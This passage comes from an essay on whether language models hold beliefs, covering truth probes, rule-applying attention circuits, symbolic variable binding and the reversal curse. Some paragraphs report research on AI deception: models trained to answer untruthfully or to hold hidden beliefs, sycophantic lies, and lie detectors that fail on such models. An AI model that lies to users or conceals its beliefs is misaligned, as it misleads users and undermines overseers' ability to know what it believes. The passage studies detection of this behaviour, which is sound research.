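The product T·P is 1 whenever the affirmative form of the statement is true. It is therefore 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so the polarity-sensitive direction may simply encode that Paris and France are associated. Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a "close association" feature as a possible reason for the trouble with negation.

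Bürger and colleagues measured each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the general direction had an AUROC of 0.98, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

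The factor of 2 in the example is arbitrary. If the polarity-sensitive part has strength c, a probe trained on affirmative statements gives them a score of T(1 + c²) and gives negated statements a score of T(1 − c²), so it swaps true and false on negated statements only if c is greater than 1.

The formula also fits a pattern that Marks and Tegmark observed in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers, the two directions become perpendicular and then align. In the formula, these directions are g + cp and g − cp, and their dot product is 1 − c², which would go from negative through zero to positive if the polarity-sensitive part, cp, weakened from layer to layer.

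### From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures with negation come mainly from the model, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested them on the negations of those statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes generalized |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
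| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models did better, and for these models the type of probe made little difference. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. In the two-direction formula, a model passes whenever c is below 1, even if the polarity-sensitive part is nearly as strong as the general one. All the models also come from one developer, so the trend may not hold for other developers' models.

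Probes trained on plain statements also worked on question answering in Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they classified answers as correct or incorrect about equally well whether the five worked examples in the prompt were all correct or three of them were wrong. The probes thus seem to track whether the final answer is correct, regardless of errors earlier in the prompt.

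As a practical test, Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter sampled answers to trivia questions, of which 55.3 per cent were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the answers, and 64.1 per cent of those were correct. Out of 100 answers, it would therefore reject about 20, only 4 of which would be correct, but it would accept 29 of the 45 wrong answers.

### "And" and "or"

For all six topics, the same probes had AUROC values above 0.5 both on sentences with "and" and on sentences with "or". They did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics: animal classes, element symbols and Spanish vocabulary. Bürger and colleagues found that a single direction generalized well to both operators once the training data included negated statements, and that adding compound sentences helped only slightly.

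A good AUROC is weaker evidence here than it seems, because an activation can achieve a perfect one without distinguishing "A and B" from "A or B". Suppose the activation for a compound sentence were just the sum of its parts' truth values, with 1 for true and −1 for false. The sum would be 2 if both parts were true, 0 if only one was, and −2 if neither was. True conjunctions would score 2 and false ones 0 or −2, while true disjunctions would score 2 or 0 and false ones −2. True sentences would always score higher than false ones with the same operator, so the AUROC would be perfect for each operator.

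The operators differ when exactly one part is true, which makes "A and B" false and "A or B" true. To detect this difference, a probe must use the same fixed threshold for both. Bürger and colleagues came closer to such a test by training a classifier only on single statements, affirmative and negated, and measuring its accuracy on compound sentences. It was more accurate than logistic regression or CCS. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than simple statements do, as they would if the model first evaluated the parts and then combined them. None of these experiments included "if-then" sentences.

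### What else a truth probe could be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection would apply even if the probes handled every operator correctly. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is well established, and these usually share other properties. A probe that appears to detect truth might instead detect whether a statement is both true and easy to check online, or whether most Westerners believe it. More training data could rule out some of these alternatives, but not those that match truth on every statement researchers can label with confidence.

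Logical consistency doesn't remove the problem, because a consistent fictional world also obeys the laws of "not", "and" and "or". A direction for "true in that fictional world" would meet all the requirements of CCS.

A probe that correctly identifies true statements may still not identify what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle who is reliably wrong about share prices. Someone could make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares.

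A 2024 study described in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this worry more concrete by testing probes on models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. A probe trained where the model is truthful could be tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same there. When the model was untruthful, probes on middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

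In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that were trained to hold hidden beliefs and whose written reasoning confirmed that they held them. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Four conditions for belief

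Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. They think a system trained to predict words could still have beliefs, since tracking the truth may help it predict text. Each condition is a matter of degree. On current evidence, LLM representations clearly meet the first condition for simple facts, partly meet the second and third, and meet the fourth only in a narrow setting.

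**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 93.9 per cent accurate on topics left out of its training. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require accuracy on disputed questions, where nobody could measure it.

**Coherence** requires the representation to be logically consistent, to cover combinations of statements and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The general truth direction does fairly well with "not", but the tests of "and" and "or" are less conclusive. Two papers also raise doubts. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, on average across 16 models, the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites, so a low score for truth need not mean the same as a high score for falsehood. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*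 (2025) rewords statements to make them less like the text a model learned from, and concludes that the separation of true from false depends on superficial resemblance to that text.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. A direction that pointed one way for cities and the other way for numbers would fail this requirement. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was only a few percentage points less accurate on German statements than on English ones, which supports uniformity. But after they removed both truth directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, using information that did not generalize to other topics. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports that probes trained on bare statements can perform poorly in chat conversations.

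*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together, including lies, produced a direction that worked on all of them. The model therefore has a general truth direction, but a probe trained on a narrow set of examples may not find it.

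**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with versions further trained as assistants. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information when they answered questions about the statements. The further training fixed their answers. From the middle layers on, the change was in the activations after the statement, where the model processes the question.

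Marks and Tegmark's edits are the best evidence that a model uses its representation of truth, but the task was only to classify statements as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a broader test, in which someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper. This would test whether marking a statement as true or false affects how the model uses it, as it must if the statement is to serve as a premise.

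## If A then B: how attention heads apply a rule to facts

To apply a rule, a model must find the right one, check whether the facts it depends on are true and draw the conclusion. McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation to GPT-OSS that reproduced how the model represents the premises of a syllogism, but it didn't explain these steps. *A Implies B* (2024) traces some of these steps through the attention heads of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B.

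A typical problem has the rules "K or L implies M" and "P implies Q". The facts are that K is true, L is false and P is true, and the model is asked whether M is true. After four or six worked examples, it should write a short proof: "K is true. K or L implies M; M True." To write the first letter, it must find the rule about M, ignore the rule about Q and choose K over L. When the models got an "or" problem wrong, the first letter of the proof was always wrong, so the experimenters concentrated on the moment just before the model writes that letter.

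On "or" problems, Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs about 83 per cent of the time and Mistral-7B about 70 per cent. The two models did worse with "and", so only the experiments on Gemma-2-27B used both operators. The main text gives the larger model's accuracy as 86 per cent, but an appendix describes it as nearly perfect.

### From the question to the right fact

An attention head computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each position available to it to set its attention weights. The information it takes from each position is called a value.

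To find the heads that matter, the experimenters ran the problem about M but replaced one head's output with its output from a run that asked about Q. The correct first letter for Q is P, so if the edit pushes the model from K towards P, the head's output depends on the question and influences the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, they found 13 such heads and sorted them into four groups. The percentages below describe one typical head from each group.

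1. Rule-locating heads work at the last letter of the question. At "M", the head gives over 85 per cent of its attention to the M in "K or L implies M".
2. Rule-moving heads work at the colon where the proof will begin. The head gives about half its attention to the "M" in the question, where the first group has left information about the rule, and copies this information to the colon.
3. Fact-processing heads also work at the colon. The head gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the sentence "K is true".
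4. Decision heads pick out the letter K itself. When the model is going to answer correctly, the head gives it about 80 per cent of its attention.

Experiments that edit a head's query, key or value separately support this division of labour. The query mattered for the rule-locating head, because where that head attends depends on the question. Only the value mattered for the rule-moving head, which attends to the same position whatever the question is, although the information there changes.

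The experimenters also reversed the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. Pasting in keys from the reversed version should make any head that normally attends to the right rule attend to the wrong one, and the rule-locating heads were the most affected.

### Whether the heads are enough

To test whether the circuit was sufficient, the experimenters asked the model about M but froze every head outside the circuit at its output for the question about Q. They then compared the logits of K and P, which are the scores a model computes for possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. In the table, 1 means that K's logit exceeds P's by as much as it does without edits, and −1 means that P's logit exceeds K's by that same amount.

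| Heads allowed to run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A small set of heads restores nearly all of the preference, and every group is needed. But the two prompts are identical up to the question, so the heads' outputs before that point are the same in both runs. The test therefore covers only the processing that depends on the question, not how the models encoded the rules and facts.

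The model's preference for K over P also shows only that it has found the right rule. To test whether it uses the facts, the experimenters made K false and L true, so that the proof should begin with L. In Mistral-7B, pasting in the facts' keys for one group of four heads in layer 16 moved the answer about 34% of the way from K to L, far more than for any other group. Changing the query of one decision head at the colon moved it about 28% of the way. Changing the decision heads' keys had little effect, which suggests that these heads don't read the truth values themselves but rely on information from the fact-processing heads. The model's answer therefore depends causally on whether K is true, though no single edit accounts for most of that effect.

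The experiment provides less evidence about rules with only one condition, where condition checking is easiest to isolate. A proof about Q begins with P whether P is true or false, so the first letter shows only which rule the model found. In the test problems for the two smaller models, P was always true. The heads' role in applying a rule whose single condition fails is untested, and the analysis stops before the model writes its conclusion about M or Q.

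Gemma-2-27B has similar groups of heads, along with some that attend to the words "and" and "or". If K is true and L is false, a proof should begin with K when the rule is "K or L implies M", and with L when the rule is "K and L implies M". Swapping these heads' outputs between the two versions strongly affected which fact the model chose to begin with. The experimenters had less computing power for this model and did not run the sufficiency test on it.

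In all three models, the main circuit becomes active only after the question. The experimenters call this "lazy" reasoning. A model may therefore have no representation of "M is true" until someone asks about M, even though the text already implies it. Small three-layer transformers trained only on these problems solved them almost perfectly, but their parts were less clearly separated than those of the other three models. When the question was about Q, the right first letter could be decoded at the end of the question after two layers.

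### Patterns that work with any words

The rules about K and M appear in the prompt, but a model can also work out a rule from examples. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1 70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. For instance, after "cup lamp cup" and "sky toe sky", which follow the pattern ABA, "pin rug" should continue with "pin". After "cup lamp lamp" and "sky toe toe", which follow ABB, it should continue with "rug". The model was right 95 per cent of the time, even though the words were random tokens and associations between particular words couldn't help.

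Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and label the third word by the role it repeats, A or B. Symbolic induction heads use the roles from the completed examples to predict the role that comes next. Retrieval heads then find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

The first causal test used two prompts with different patterns but the same answer. One contains "cup lamp cup" and ends with "pin rug", while the other contains "lamp cup cup" and ends with "rug pin". Both should continue with "pin", and in both, the third word of the first example is "cup". But "cup" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head's output represents this role, pasting it from the second prompt into the first should favour "rug", which is the right answer to neither. Yang and colleagues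 measured the change as

s = (z′(rug) − z′(pin)) − (z(rug) − z(pin)),

where z is a logit before the edit and z′ the same logit afterwards. If "rug" starts 4 points behind "pin" and ends 2 points ahead, s is 6.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues kept the pattern the same and swapped only the words in the unfinished example, which identifies heads that carry the answer word itself. They also recorded where the heads attended, and compared their outputs across prompts to see whether outputs for the same role or for the same word were more alike.

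| Heads | Where edits changed the answer | Where the heads attend | What makes their outputs similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early layers, at the last word of each example | From that word to the matching word before it | Mostly the same role |
| Symbolic induction | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | To the last word of each completed example | Mostly the same role |
| Retrieval | Later layers, at the end of the prompt | To the word that should come next | The same word |

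Finally, they disabled heads one after another, starting with those that had the largest causal effect. For all three types, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to cause a similar drop.

In a longer version of the work, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families and added analogies between strings of letters and between words. They found strong evidence of the same stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, but less clear evidence in GPT-2.

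### "Has role A" or "is the answer"

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 model from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt contained one complete example before the unfinished one. Symbol abstraction heads appeared in the first layers, but the other two types did not. Instead, the network kept the words for roles A and B in separate subspaces at the end of the prompt. Over the following layers, it rotated these subspaces according to the pattern until the right word was in the position from which the output is read.

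A probe that works on ABA prompts cannot distinguish a record of roles from a record of the answer, because the word in role A is always the answer. Li and Webb therefore trained a probe on one pattern and tested it on the other. The unfinished example always used the same two words, but in either order. With "pin" and "rug", there are four cases:

| Pattern | Unfinished example | "Pin" has role A | "Pin" is the answer |
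|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | pin rug | Yes | Yes |
| ABA | rug pin | No | No |
| ABB | pin rug | Yes | No |
| ABB | rug pin | No | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two rows could have learned either column, the role or the answer. The two differ in every ABB case, so a probe that learned one will be wrong about the other there. Li and Webb also trained probes on ABB and tested them on ABA, then averaged the two results.

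The probes followed the role 100 per cent of the time in layers 0 to 4, 71 per cent in layer 5 and 27 per cent in layer 6. From layer 7 to the last layer, layer 11, they always followed the answer. The network thus seems to start with a record that is the same for both patterns and convert it into the answer. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements have a similar problem.

This result is weaker evidence of an abstract role than it appears, because the first word of the unfinished example always has role A. The early layers may record only that "pin" came first. The completed example gives better evidence because its third word can have either role.

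### How varied the training data must be

To test how general the representation of a role was, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts, then added the difference between the two averages to the activations for new words. The flip rate is how often this edit made the network give the answer for the opposite pattern. It will be high only if roughly the same vector represents the role for different words.

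The table shows the flip rate at the point in training when accuracy first reached 95 per cent.

| Words in the vocabulary | Patterns | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

Networks with small vocabularies therefore solved the task before they had a general representation of the roles. With much longer training, their flip rates rose sharply too. In one comparison with 50 words, the full-sized network took about 6.5 times as long to develop the representation as to reach 95 per cent accuracy. A two-layer network developed the representation and reached high accuracy together, perhaps because it was too small to learn the shortcut.

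The clearest shortcut appeared when each word was restricted to one role. If some words appear only as A and all the others only as B, the network can identify the pattern from the third word alone, without comparing it with anything. Networks trained on 100 words with this restriction solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but their flip rate was near zero, compared with 98 per cent without the restriction. They also failed when the words exchanged roles. Networks trained with a larger vocabulary passed this reversed test even under the full restriction.

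The network's design mattered much less. Three altered transformers reached flip rates of about 90 to 100 per cent, and so did a network with no attention, although it took about twice as long to learn the task. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network has an editable representation of the role, but not that attention heads compute it. Li and Webb do not know how the network without attention computes the role. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports a comparable mechanism in a model with attention and only two layers, trained on sequences generated from abstract templates.

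These findings bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that a theory explain why systematic thought is necessary. Networks of the same design were all accurate on problems like those they had trained on, but only some had a general representation of the roles, so neither the design nor success at the task guaranteed one. Whether a network had one depended on its training data and how long it trained.

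### Following a variable to its value

In the ABA task, each role leads directly to a word. A variable in a computer program may refer to another variable, which may refer to yet another. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs to follow such chains. A program might contain the lines k = 4, m = k and t = m, followed by a question about the value of t. Each program had 16 assignments, and the answer was up to four steps away from the variable in the question. The assignments outside the correct chain were distractors, some of which branched off from it.

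The network first learned only that the answer must be a digit, which gave it about 12 per cent accuracy. It then began to output the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56 per cent because the longer chains usually started near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose to over 99.9 per cent, whatever the length of the chain.

To trace the final method, the experimenters ran the network on a program, changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 4 to 7, and ran it again. They then pasted vectors from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time. If the network then answered 7, the pasted vector carried the value. In the example, the value would move from the 4 to the k in m = k, then to the m in t = m, and finally to the question. One head in layer 8 helped with both the second and third steps, so the network did not learn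 an entirely separate mechanism for each step.

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory, in which a variable's name is the address and its value is the content. They found separate directions for names and numbers. Swapping only the 10 number directions had the predicted effect 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping the 26 name directions did so 87.08 per cent of the time.

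The network also kept its earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the network usually moved its value straight to the end of the question after the first layer, without following the chain. It used the general method only when the shortcut would have been wrong. In programs with four steps, the trace disappeared after the second step even though the network still answered correctly, so editing one vector at a time doesn't fully explain its method.

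### Whether A, B and k are symbols in the full sense

Yang and colleagues look for two properties of symbol processing. Invariance means that a variable has the same representation whatever its value, and indirection means that the variable refers to content stored elsewhere. The retrieval heads are good evidence of indirection because they use a role to find a word at another position. Invariance holds only approximately. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were somewhat more similar when the words were the same, so the role was never completely separate from the word.

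Newell and Simon's definition also requires that a symbol be able to occur in larger expressions that the system builds and changes. Exchanging A for B at the end of an example changes the completion as it should, so a pattern such as ABA has some of the properties of an expression. But none of these experiments negated A or put it in an "if-then" rule. In this task, A means little more than "whatever came first in this example", whereas a variable in a programming language can stand for anything and appear in any formula.

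The program-reading network comes closer, because its variables can refer to other variables. But its training included all 26 letters used in the test, so there is no evidence that it could bind a value to an unfamiliar name. It can also follow only chains of limited length, because information passes through the layers once per prediction and each step in the chain uses some of those layers, whereas an ordinary program interpreter can repeat the same instruction as often as necessary.

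*A Implies B* relies mostly on attention patterns as evidence for the circuit for K, L and M. These patterns show where information moves but not what form it takes, so the heads could be passing on a structured representation of the rule or only a pointer to its place in the text. The experiments show that a model can use stated conditions in a short deduction, but they don't establish whether it can use "K is true" in other kinds of inference.

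Yang and colleagues view the same kind of evidence more favourably. They think it supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that abstract reasoning needs some form of symbol processing, but counts against the further claim that this processing must be built in. I think the second conclusion is safer, because networks can clearly learn mechanisms that resemble variables. The first is less secure because Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies show that a network can do well on an abstract task, at least with familiar words, before it has such mechanisms.

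### When a model has the mechanism but gets the answer wrong

Yang and colleagues ran their causal and attention tests only on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the circuit they found may not explain its mistakes. *A Implies B* leaves the analysis of errors to future work, although it does describe one head in Gemma-2-9B that responds unreliably to truth values. This head usually finds the right fact for a rule like "P implies Q" but is inconsistent with "K or L implies M", and the researchers left it out of the circuit. Mistral-7B's answers showed a similar pattern, with 96 per cent accuracy on rules with one condition and 70 per cent on "or" rules.

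The traces of particular words in the heads' outputs may cause other mistakes. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces could help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same. This explanation is still a hypothesis because they did not test whether removing the traces improved reasoning.

Some failures seem to happen because the model doesn't fully activate a mechanism it already has. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, followed the three stages of abstraction, induction and retrieval in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt increased. The circuit was already working when the prompt had too few examples for high accuracy. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but pasting in activations from prompts with a different number of examples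 raised it to 88 per cent. The causal contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

With no examples, the same kind of edit raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent. Accuracy started low because nothing in the prompt indicates which rule to follow, not because the model failed to reason. Wessel also used function vectors, which are summaries of a task that some heads compute from examples. Adding these vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. This fits an earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that the heads producing function vectors are largely the symbolic induction heads. The vector can replace the stage that works out which role comes next, but the model must still find the word that fills that role.

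These figures don't measure how reliably the best models of 2026 apply rules. *A Implies B* notes that its problems are simple by the standards of models that reason at length in writing. Such models can write down an intermediate conclusion and read it later, so a circuit that produces one token explains a smaller part of how they reach an answer.

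## Learned in training but unavailable for reasoning

The facts about Greg and Anna and the rules about K and M were all in the prompt, so the models had vectors for them when answering. But a language model learns most facts in training and stores them only in its weights, and its activations may not represent such a fact until an input requires it.

### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

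Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that knowledge in a network's weights may not divide into separate beliefs. They built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 propositions about animals, ten true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and six false ones such as "Fish have legs". They trained it until its output was consistently above 0.9 for the true propositions and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also classified new propositions correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

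If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, such a network has only 68 weights. Each answer depends on many of them, and each weight affects the answers for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of the network represents "Dogs have fur". They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, but nobody could identify which difference stored the extra fact.

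Everyday explanations assume that beliefs are more separable than this. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler says he slept at the hotel and came back on the train, and Clouseau infers that he is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both. Ramsey and colleagues held that no such question makes sense for their network. They argued that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind, but holds that failing to vindicate beliefs does not show that they don't exist. Quantum physics, for example, doesn't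 vindicate our ordinary idea of tables, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables.

Some critics replied that the activations, unlike the weights, represent propositions separately, since each proposition produces its own pattern in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today, but the pattern for a proposition exists only while the network is processing it, and the network can have only one pattern at a time. Other critics identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one can't contribute to an inference while the others are inactive.

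The limit of one pattern at a time matters less for a transformer. Feng and Steinhardt could edit the representation of Greg's country separately from that of Anna's and see which answer depended on it. Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask which answer depended on a particular piece of information in their network.

They also conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if networks turned out to store propositions separately in some hidden way. Later research on language models found something partly like this. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes work by Meng and colleagues, who changed factual associations by editing a model's weights, and by Geva and colleagues, who located such associations in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. According to Geva and colleagues, each association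 pairs a key with a value, so a vector for one thing retrieves information about another. These associations are more separable than anything in the animal network, but they still fall short of beliefs because they work only from key to value.

### Facts that work in one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models by training GPT-3 on invented facts. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each appeared in 30 wordings. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

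The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model. For the last column, the experimenters put the statement in the prompt, after three worked examples, instead of training the model on it.

| Statement | Learned in training, asked in the same order | Learned in training, asked in reverse | In the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
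| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The model can therefore get from "A is B" to "B is A", but only when "A is B" is in its context. After training on name-first statements, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so strict scoring doesn't explain the zeros. Increasing the training set to 40,000 documents didn't help a smaller GPT-3 model either. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" changes how the model represents A, so that A predicts B better, but the update doesn't reward predicting A from B.

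Another of their experiments trained models on instructions for answering particular questions, which are simple "if-then" rules. One version put the question first (answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web"), and the other put the answer first (answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?"). Each training set contained 1,100 instructions and, for 1,000 of them, the question followed by its answer. The test used the remaining 100 questions. Llama-1 models answered over 80 per cent correctly when the instructions had put the question first, but under 7 per cent when the answer had come first. Both versions express the same rule, yet the models rarely applied it when its condition came last in the training text.

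Evidence from real facts is less direct. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. When Berglund and colleagues took the 1,573 pairs it had supplied and asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. However, the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and its developers may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

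The failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did much better on reversed questions.

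All these models are long outdated, so their scores are not evidence about the models of 2026. But a correct answer from a current model would not show that the problem is gone, because large training sets often contain the same fact in both orders, and a model that has seen both doesn't need to reverse anything. A fair test still needs invented facts, or obscure ones that appear in the training data in only one order.

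### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A model may also be able to state a fact but unable to use it in the next step of reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's date and city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. The training data contained five versions of each biography, worded differently and with the sentences in random order. After training, the models could state almost everyone's birth date and 98 per cent of the majors.

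Allen-Zhu and Li next trained the models on questions that required one more step, such as "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" The training questions covered up to half the people, and the test questions covered the other half. For questions about majors, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, which the models had to learn from the training questions. Some models had to answer immediately. Others learned from a mixture of direct answers and answers that first stated the relevant fact, as in "October. Yes."

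The table gives the percentage of correct answers about people in the test half.

| Question | People in training questions | Baseline | Answer at once | State the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
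| How much luckier is one major than the other? | 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The last column shows that the models had learned both the facts and the luckiness scores, since they could state the facts and could compare majors once they had written them down. They did poorly when answering directly because they had no way to get from a stored major to its score without writing. Even when training included answers that stated the fact first, their direct answers hardly improved.

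The operations themselves aren't the difficulty either. Allen-Zhu and Li note that GPT-4 could tell whether the sum of two numbers up to 12 was even without writing down the sum, when the numbers were in the prompt. Once a model writes "October", the month is in the text too, and the model can process it like any other word there.

A birth month in these models is like the grammar rule in Stich's example, which affects what a speaker does but can't be used in most inferences. With enough examples, the models did learn to classify the months of people they had never been asked about. But even after questions about 10,000 people, they were only about 76 per cent accurate at sorting twelve months into two groups. Learning each new use of the fact separately, from so many examples, is a little like adding another trigger to fan network A for every new device.

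GPT-4 showed similar weaknesses on questions about real people. It correctly identified the older of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 only 52.3 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, though it could state their birth dates almost perfectly. When given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent of the time. Finding the previous verse of the Bible was easier because GPT-4 could write down the verse number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed on examples of these tasks, but both have since been superseded by models that routinely reason in writing before they answer.

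### Two facts from separate documents

A model could also reason from two facts it learned in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with 693 invented two-fact chains. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model learned these facts from separate documents and needed both to answer the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

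For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-part question, answered both directly and with the intermediate step written out, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, in 30 wordings each. The experimenters trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data and tested them on the 243 chains. All four recalled the single facts and did well on the two-part questions when they could write "Hay" first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, the right answers were also no more probable than answers shuffled between questions.

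Llama 3 8B scored above zero on the same kind of question when both facts about Russ and Hay had been in one training document, and also when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. In the first case, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing may teach the model to connect them directly, so that it never has to combine two facts. In the second, the model doesn't have to look up either fact in its weights, and its attention heads can reach both.

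### When the first answer arrives too late

One proposed explanation for the failure is the order of the layers. A transformer goes through its layers in order, once per token. Suppose the weights that supply "Russ's spouse is Hay" are in layer 20 and the weights for "Hay was born in Showing" are in layer 10. By the time the model retrieves Hay, it has already passed the layer where it could look up Hay's birthplace. If the model writes "Hay", the word becomes part of the text and goes through all the layers from the beginning, so the second lookup can succeed.

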